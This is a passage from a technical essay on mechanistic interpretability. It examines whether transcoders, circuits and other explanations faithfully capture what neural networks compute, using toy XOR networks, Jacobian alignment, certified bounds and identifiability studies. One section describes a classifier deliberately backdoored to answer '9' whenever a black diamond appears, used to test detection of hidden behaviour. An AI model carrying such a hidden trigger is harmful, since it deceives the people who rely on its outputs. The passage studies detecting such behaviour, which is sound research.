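| 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 |

A transcoder learns such a feature only if its training data repeats an input and its training favours few active features. The right mechanism needs three features to handle p, while the memorising feature handles it alone. Olah varied both factors and found that their product determined whether the feature formed. Repeating p in 5% of the data was enough for one to appear, though only marginally.

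A memorising feature can be accurate, since a language model may well have memorised some of its training texts, and a transcoder should then show that. But here the layer does nothing special with p, so the feature describes something that happens only in the transcoder.

### Matching Jacobians

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss. Calculating whole Jacobians would be very expensive, so the method multiplies both by a random vector v and compares the results:

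‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖².

The average of this over suitable random vectors is proportional to the squared difference between the matrices. For example, if v is (1, 0, 0), the true layer gives (1, 0, 0) and the memorising feature gives (1, 1, 1), so training penalises the feature even though its output at p is exactly right. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the ordinary features for the first three coordinates remained slightly off.

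A Jacobian depends only on a function's values near a point, so matching Jacobians extends the comparison from the training inputs to their immediate surroundings. It doesn't compare intermediate steps directly. Olah argues that for a single ReLU layer the Jacobian is closely related to those steps, because it is a sum with one term for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights. Reordering the neurons or shifting scale between their input and output weights doesn't change the Jacobian, so comparing Jacobians avoids the arbitrariness of raw weights.

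Olah describes the results as very preliminary and notes two difficulties. A transcoder could achieve a spurious match through barely active features with large weights, which change the Jacobian but hardly affect the output. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those things, which a readable replacement should probably leave out.

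Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how well transcoders match the Jacobians of real language models. Their measure, Jacobian alignment, is the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians. It is 1 if they are proportional, and 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58, for the two small matrices above.

At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, the transcoder's alignment with the MLP was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, which are transcoder features whose input and output weights closely resemble those of a single neuron in the original layer. These features alone matched the whole transcoder's alignment, while the remaining features reached about 0.05.

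The remaining features were also less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about 32,000 features, and the two shared roughly 9,800, of which 7,600 were neuron features. If retraining produces similar outputs from a different set of features, it is hard to argue that each set reveals the model's own steps.

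A replacement simpler than a transcoder keeps only the most active neurons in each layer and passes the result through a trained linear map. It reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct apparently makes little difference to the model's predictions.

These results are a serious problem for treating every transcoder feature as a part of the model, but they don't show that the other features are useless. Gemma represented "red" with three neurons that also responded to unrelated things, and transcoder features that mixed a few neurons gave a cleaner signal. Olah's point about spread-out features is also a reason not to expect an alignment near 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only Jacobians and didn't test whether the features respond correctly to larger interventions.

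### Two steps collapsed into one

An ordinary transcoder can differ only to a limited extent from the model's own method, because it has to match the true activations after every layer. Olah compares this to requiring two sorting procedures to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably force them to be the same procedure. Cross-layer transcoders loosen the requirement, since a first-layer feature can supply a later layer's output directly.

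*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem on a small network that the researchers wrote by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

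g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs for which the answer is true, and set the outputs of both layers directly. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the values that should be zero. An ordinary transcoder for the second layer recovered the real second step, which takes e, f, g and h as its inputs.

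The following formula is a simplified version of such a shortcut. Write s for a − b and t for c − d. Then

i′ = ReLU(s + t − 3) + ReLU(s − t − 3) + ReLU(−s + t − 3) + ReLU(−s − t − 3).

Each term recognises one of the four inputs for which the answer is true. On the 16 inputs, i and i′ are extensionally equal, but they come apart elsewhere:

| Test on (a, b, c, d) | Network's i | Shortcut's i′ |
|---|---|---|
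| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), outside the 16 inputs | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1), with g set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row uses a new input, and the fourth uses a familiar input but changes a value inside the network. This change affects the network's second layer but not the shortcut, which has already computed its answer from a, b, c and d.

The sparsity penalty can lead training to favour shortcuts like this. It depends on the length of all the feature's output vectors joined end to end into one vector, so once a first-layer feature is active, letting it write to further layers adds little to the penalty. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, whereas four separate features with one such vector each have a total length of 4. The researchers suggest measuring the length separately for each layer and adding up the results.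 One commenter who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little difference in how activity was spread across the layers.

For real language models, the evidence is indirect. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number at every layer. In a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the influence on the top prediction came from features in the first two layers. With ordinary transcoders, the influence built up steadily across the layers.

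The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT software licence. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features contributed to the prediction. They were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no equivalent features, and its graph made the recitation look like pure memorisation.

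The verb features are fairly convincing because changing them also affected the model on other text. But nobody knows the true mechanism for the licence, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be correct. For the Gemma comparisons, they used two existing sets of transcoders from different sources, so some of the differences may not be caused by writing across layers.

### Whether the route matters if the predictions are right

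In the comments on the study, one reader asked for inputs on which the transcoder and the network give different outputs. The reader thought faithfulness was about behavior on inputs unlike the training data. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, liked the proposed test but considered faithfulness a stronger claim, because two models could both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader declined to argue about definitions, but cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs.

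Another reader thought it should be possible to build a one-layer transcoder that was right on every XOR input, and asked whether its circuit would then matter. Lange replied that such a transcoder could be perfectly accurate but never faithful, because the original model's circuit has two steps. On this view, a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the task.

The first reader's position fits the substitution rule well, but it leaves out predictions about interventions. In the fourth row of the table, the input is one of the original 16, yet the shortcut gives the wrong answer once someone changes g. A researcher who wants to edit a model or monitor one of its intermediate values needs these predictions to be correct, though someone who only wants to forecast the model's answers may not.

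### Certified bounds on the gap

Since transcoders are rarely exact, it would help to know how far they can be from the original across a whole set of inputs. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, define an approximate version of extensional equality. A transcoder TC is δ-equivalent to an MLP layer on a set H if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in H.

The symbol ‖·‖_∞ stands for the largest difference in any coordinate. If δ is 0, the two functions are extensionally equal on H. For sparse autoencoders, the definition compares the autoencoder's output with its input.

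To build the set H, Ladner and Althoff paraphrase a sentence by replacing words with synonyms or having a language model rephrase it. They record the activations at a chosen word across the paraphrases and draw a box around them. The box contains infinitely many points, so they can't check each one. They calculate a region that is certain to contain every possible difference, which gives an upper bound on the smallest valid δ. They get a lower bound by searching the box for the point with the largest difference they can find.

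Assuming the worst about the layer and the transcoder separately would weaken the bound, as with compact proofs, so the two are combined first. For example, suppose the layer computes x and the transcoder computes 0.9x, with x between −1 and 1. Taking their extremes separately allows a difference of up to 1.9, but subtracting first gives 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in absolute value.

For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified bound was typically below 1. Differences of that size also occur between the original model's activations on different paraphrases. The gap grew in later layers and was generally larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders, which have the easier task of copying their input. The lower bounds also rose with depth, so loose upper bounds don't fully explain the trend.

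Ladner and Althoff then retrained the sparse autoencoder at layer 6 to keep its errors small across the whole box. This tightened the certified bound by about 90%, and the average number of active features on the original sentences fell from 74 to 14. But the median bound was still about 50, and only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box.

That last result doesn't necessarily mean the autoencoder is unfaithful, because the model itself is fragile. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful replacement for a fragile model should have fragile features. An autoencoder whose features never changed would look stable even though we could learn nothing about the model from it. The bound on δ is more useful here because it compares the original and the replacement on the same activation.

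The box may also make the results look worse than they would be for real text, because it includes combinations of coordinates that no paraphrase produces, and the search for bad cases can use them. Certified guarantees need some such region, but a failure inside it isn't always a failure on an actual sentence.

A bound on one layer's error doesn't by itself bound the error of the whole model. If the replacement matches the original layer exactly, every later layer receives the same input and so gives the same output. But if the replacement's output is off by 0.1, a later layer that multiplies its input by 10 turns that error into 1. Ladner and Althoff propose to certify the layers one after another, checking that each layer's possible outputs fit inside the box assumed for the next layer's inputs. They can't yet do this for a complete language model. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes were about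 five times too small.

A small δ also does not guarantee that the two functions respond alike to small changes in input. The function 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. A certified bound on the difference in outputs therefore cannot replace a comparison of Jacobians.

### What interventions add to matching outputs

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that matching outputs is a behavioural test. Two mechanisms that always give the same output in the tests score as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the replacement correspond to nothing in the original.

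They regard interventions as the best available standard. Their example comes from Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph suggested that the model first represents Texas and then answers "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features and added California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The features in this experiment belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model. If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, its graph would tend to predict effects that the original model doesn't show. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces dependence on the replacement without removing it, because the researchers still used the transcoder's features to choose what to change.

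Ameisen and colleagues explain that with attention fixed, a feature's direct effect on another feature is almost bound to match the graph, since both come from the same weights. The real test is whether changing a feature has the predicted effects later in the model. They also usually change several features at once, often by more than the features' normal range, and report results for the layer where the effect is largest. A correct "Sacramento" is therefore good evidence that something like the state's identity affects the answer, but much weaker evidence for the particular features and connections in the graph.

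Some interventions don't need a transcoder. In the XOR network, removing the second-layer neuron leaves the network unable to give the final answer. The cross-layer transcoder has no active feature at that layer, so the experiment reveals a step that the transcoder skips even though it agrees with the network on all 16 inputs.

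## What can be claimed about what a model computes

Tests that compare internal values reject many explanations that would pass a comparison of outputs. If they rejected all explanations but one, a researcher could say which algorithm the network uses. In statistics, a parameter is identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to interpretability, where an explanation is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

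### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to check the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example computes the XOR of two inputs, using two hidden layers of three neurons each.

In one search, researchers looked for circuits, meaning subsets of a network's neurons and connections, that still computed XOR without error after everything else was deleted. They found 85. They then tried to label each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to follow from the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had about 536 valid labellings on average, for a total of 45,543.

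Another search began with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, testing each match with interchange interventions. The researchers tried only two formulas on this network. Both passed, with 159 perfect-scoring matches between them.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the average number of labellings from 107,000 to 285,000.

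A smaller XOR network shows how so many explanations can arise. Suppose its two neurons and its output are

h = ReLU(a + b)

k = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h − 2k.

| Input (a, b) | h | k | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h takes three values, so a researcher has to choose a threshold between "false" and "true". h is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.5 and an AND gate if it is 1.5. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a second XOR network, where one neuron counts as a NAND gate (false only if both inputs are true) with a threshold of −0.003 and as a NOR gate (true only if both inputs are false) with a threshold of 0.321.

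Redundant neurons also allow more explanations. In that second network, two neurons in the first hidden layer can both stand for A OR B, so a formula that includes this value can take it from either neuron.

Some of the explanations hardly disagree, though. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas on the second network, and four passed. Two of them were

(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)

NOT ((A AND B) OR NOT (A OR B)).

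De Morgan's law turns one formula into the other, and they differ only in which activations they label true and which false. The other two formulas compute XOR the same way and then combine it with A OR B again, which doesn't change the result. All 12 matches across the four formulas use the same neuron for A AND B or its negation, so the number of matches exaggerates how much the matches disagree. The labelled circuits are a more serious problem, because those counts already ignore swapped labels, and a neuron that is NAND in one labelling can still be NOR in another.

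### Different circuits in language models

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ran a search algorithm many times on one task and compared the results. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. The conditions differed only in how often the words appeared in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed condition, each with three sets of prompts, and extracted 75 circuits across the five models.

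The algorithm starts with the whole model and tests its connections one at a time. It replaces each connection's value with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and removes the connection if the model's predictions barely change.

In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 38.5%. Most of the variation therefore came from rerunning the search on new prompts.

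The researchers then tested whether the connections found for only one band did anything specific to that band, by adding them to a core shared by all five conditions and measuring the gain in accuracy. Depending on the model, the average gain on other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the connections came from. The researchers also swapped internal representations between bands and found them interchangeable. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits in these transformers differed in both structure and function.

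This is good evidence that finding two different circuits doesn't show that a model uses two mechanisms. It is weaker evidence that the mechanism is exactly the same for every band, because the study looked only at connections between whole components and didn't test for differences between token positions or between features within a component. The circuits also weren't fully interchangeable as they stood. In the largest model, those found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but those found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words.

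Their results also depend on how one runs a circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, even those the search removed. In these experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore seem to explain a behaviour because of connections that are not part of it.

### Accepting any explanation that works

One response is to stop asking for a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several incompatible explanations are harmless if each supports the predictions and interventions people need.

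Whether a function that gives the same outputs is enough depends on what it is needed for. For the small XOR network, |a − b| gives all four outputs correctly, but nothing in it corresponds to k, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone sets k to 0.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) object in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that practical success usually has to extend beyond the test. Success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if the proxy rules out explanations that would pass there but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to language models that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and classifiers of internal activations that fail on a new kind of data.

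The objection doesn't apply when someone has tested a use directly and doesn't intend to extend it. But people often study a model's internals because they can't test the model in the situations that worry them most, and then it matters which of the explanations that fit the evidence is right.

### Adding more criteria

Another response is to make the tests stricter, for example by preferring simpler explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also question whether an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than an entirely different one. In the small XOR network, "the output is 1 if the inputs differ" is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it leaves out both neurons.

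Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose a set of conditions instead. They divide the network into stages and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. One function translates activations into readable values, and another translates the readable values back. Each of the four conditions they test must hold with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution:

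- The program's values after each step match the network's translated values when both start from the input.
- Each step gives the right values when it starts from the network's own translated values.
- The network's final answer stays the same if the program replaces all its stages up to a given point.
- The final answer stays the same if the program replaces any single stage.

The conditions on single steps don't guarantee the conditions on longer stretches, because small errors can add up.

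Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five variables. In their interpretation, the first layer works out the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer check different assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

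The simpler of two descriptions of the 34 neurons lists the assignments that activate each neuron, and the more detailed one uses a decision tree for each. The percentages below are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals.

| Description of the neurons | Internal values don't all match | Final answer changes when the description replaces the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |
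| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |

The decision trees describe the internal values better, but the lists preserve the answers better. When there are several criteria, no one description may be best on all of them, and someone then has to decide which kind of error matters more.

The results also depend on the translation back into activations. The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's values into the network. Without this amplification, the decision trees changed the answer on about 25% of formulas and the lists on about 13%. A good score with amplified values shows that the later stage responds correctly to a strong signal, but not necessarily to the signals it normally gets.

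Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier account of how a network does modular addition. The account matched the network perfectly when they treated two intermediate states as equal if both had the same later effects, but failed on every input when they compared the values rounded to one decimal place. As with sorting, whether the account describes the steps correctly depends on which differences between states count.

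### Claiming only what the explanations share

A researcher can also report only what every acceptable explanation has in common. In the second XOR network, for example, all 12 matches assign A AND B, or its negation, to the same neuron. The researcher can make this specific claim about the network's internals without choosing between the formulas.

However, explanations can share too few parts to account for what the model does. In the language models, the connections common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the circuits' accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. Connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. If a network has two interchangeable neurons and each explanation uses a different one, the explanations share neither neuron. They still share the claim that at least one of the two carries the value,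 so it is better to look for shared claims than for shared components.

Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, the two formulas related by De Morgan's law are equivalent, provided that a translation may swap true and false. "OR and not AND" isn't equivalent to "a and not b, or b and not a". The small XOR network implements the first but can't implement the second, because h and k have the same values on (0, 1) as on (1, 0).

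Which networks count as implementations under this definition depends on how freely one may translate activations into the interpretation's variables and on how detailed the interpretation is. If any translation is allowed, the definition barely constrains which networks count. Every XOR network implements the interpretation "it computes XOR", while a neuron-by-neuron description may have only one implementation. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that relate equivalence to the similarity of two networks' activations, and the bounds loosen as interpretations become less specific.

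They also tried their measure on language models, with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, where 1 means the measure can't distinguish the models.

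This result agrees with the earlier work but isn't fully independent of it, because Sun and Toneva generated variants of a model by changing components outside the circuit that the earlier studies had found. A search that found a different circuit would have given them a different list of components to change.

### Four claims about one network

"The network computes XOR as OR and not AND" can express several claims, and each needs different evidence.

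| Claim | Evidence needed | Does an extensionally equal rewrite preserve it? |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation accounts for the average loss on D | Losses on the items in D | Yes, if the functions are equal on D |
| It gives the same function on a stated domain | A proof, or a check of every input in the domain | Yes, on that domain |
| Its steps match internal values under stated interventions | The same interventions on the network and the explanation | Only if the rewrite keeps those values and their effects |
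| It is the only algorithm that does so | A search or proof that rules out every rival in a stated class | No |

**Average loss.** Errors can cancel in the average here too. Suppose a network trained badly on XOR computes OR. It is wrong only on (1, 1), so its average squared error over the four inputs is 0.25. A researcher who thinks it computes NAND will expect an error only on (0, 0), which also gives an average of 0.25.

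A rewrite with the same losses on D preserves the average, though not necessarily the causal scrubbing score.

Four runs are enough to show that the small XOR network computes the same function as |a − b| if the only possible inputs are 0 and 1. They aren't enough if the inputs can be any real numbers, because on (0.5, 0.5) the network gives 1 and |a − b| gives 0.

Some networks allow a direct test of equality on all real inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use networks that multiply values where an ordinary transformer would apply a ReLU or a softmax. Such a network is a polynomial, so its coefficients determine its output on every input. Their measure, tensor similarity, uses only the weights to calculate the result of comparing two networks' outputs on normally distributed inputs.

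For example, these two polynomials both compute XOR on inputs of 0 and 1:

p = a + b − 2ab

q = (a − b)².

If a and b are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of p² is 6, the average of q² is 12, and the average of pq is 4. The similarity is 4/√(6 × 12), or about 0.47, so the measure shows that p and q are different functions even though they agree on the four inputs.

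Tensor similarity helps find behaviour that ordinary test data doesn't trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise digits, then taught it to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. This worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. They then measured how sharply different methods separated versions of the network from before and after the diamond training, with higher scores meaning sharper separation. Comparing outputs on ordinary images scored 0.09, while tensor similarity scored 0.24, or 0.43 for the "9" output alone. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but this requires knowing about the diamond in advance.

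A similarity of 1 guarantees only that the two networks' functions are the same up to a positive factor. The paper makes a stronger claim, that the measure verifies whether networks have "identical internal logic". A network that calculates (a − b)² by subtracting and squaring scores 1 against one that calculates a², b² and 2ab separately, although their steps differ. A network also scores 1 against a copy of itself with every output doubled, although the copy can have a different loss. The guarantee doesn't cover ordinary transformers, because their functions aren't polynomials.

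To test whether "OR and not AND" describes the internal steps of the small XOR network, let h stand for OR and k for AND. Take k = 1 from the run on (1, 1) and put it into the run on (0, 1). The explanation predicts 0, because AND is now true, but the network gives 1 − 2 = −1. Whether this counts as agreement depends on the stated test. If an output above 0.5 counts as true and anything else as false, the explanation passes here and on every other swap of h or k. If the numbers have to match, it fails.

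The function |a − b| has the same outputs on the four inputs, but a researcher can't use it to support this claim. When the function is written as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), its graph has one node that is 1 only on (1, 0) and another that is 1 only on (0, 1), and nothing in the network behaves like either. Other rewrites preserve the claim, such as storing 2k instead of k and subtracting it without multiplying by 2.

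Passing a test that swaps values between runs doesn't show that an algorithm is the only one that fits the network. Another algorithm passes on the small XOR network. It counts how many inputs are 1 and then checks whether the count is exactly 1. If the pair (h, k) represents the count, swapping the pair between runs always has the predicted effect.

Knowing OR and AND is equivalent to knowing the count, so these may be two descriptions of the same algorithm. A claim of uniqueness therefore has to state which descriptions it treats as the same, and which algorithms and translations the researcher considered. Méloux and colleagues searched for algorithms and translations in networks with only a few neurons and nearly always found several explanations. Extensional equality can't help to establish uniqueness, since each new rewrite is another candidate to rule out.

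### Wording and new inputs

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they allow, and the explanations that their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet.

A scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl can be used to sort claims about what a model computes by the kind of evidence they need. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can write that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can write that intervening on that layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism,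 or that the mechanism will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that the wording of 53.5% of 185 claims could suggest more than the method supported. The figure falls to 47% without the cases that rest only on conventional wording. Language models did the labelling, with only moderate agreement. Joshi and colleagues caution that the study doesn't show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

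Their scheme puts "computes" in the strongest category, along with "encodes" and "the circuit". This is too strict for some uses of the word. "The network computes XOR on inputs of 0 and 1" can be a claim about outputs, which four runs establish, one for each pair of inputs. "Neuron k computes AND" requires more evidence because it describes an internal step. The scheme also lists causal scrubbing among the methods that can support claims in the strongest category. This is generous, since Redwood Research says some incorrect hypotheses can pass the test.

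Claims also differ in how far they extend to new inputs. For example, Palumbo and colleagues' account of how the first layer reads clauses was right on every formula in their test set. They can therefore be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 4 in 100,000 formulas of that kind. The result doesn't cover formulas with more clauses or more variables.

A researcher who extends a claim about interventions to new inputs also has to assume that the relevant causes work the same way on those inputs. The theory of causal transportability concerns when this assumption is justified. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether researchers can use the theory to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will carry over to.

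In the small XOR network, one part of the explanation holds for more inputs than another. The output is h − 2k for all real inputs, so setting k to 0 always makes the output equal to h. But k represents AND only on the original four inputs. On (2, 0), k is 1 even though b is 0, and the network outputs 0 even though the inputs differ.
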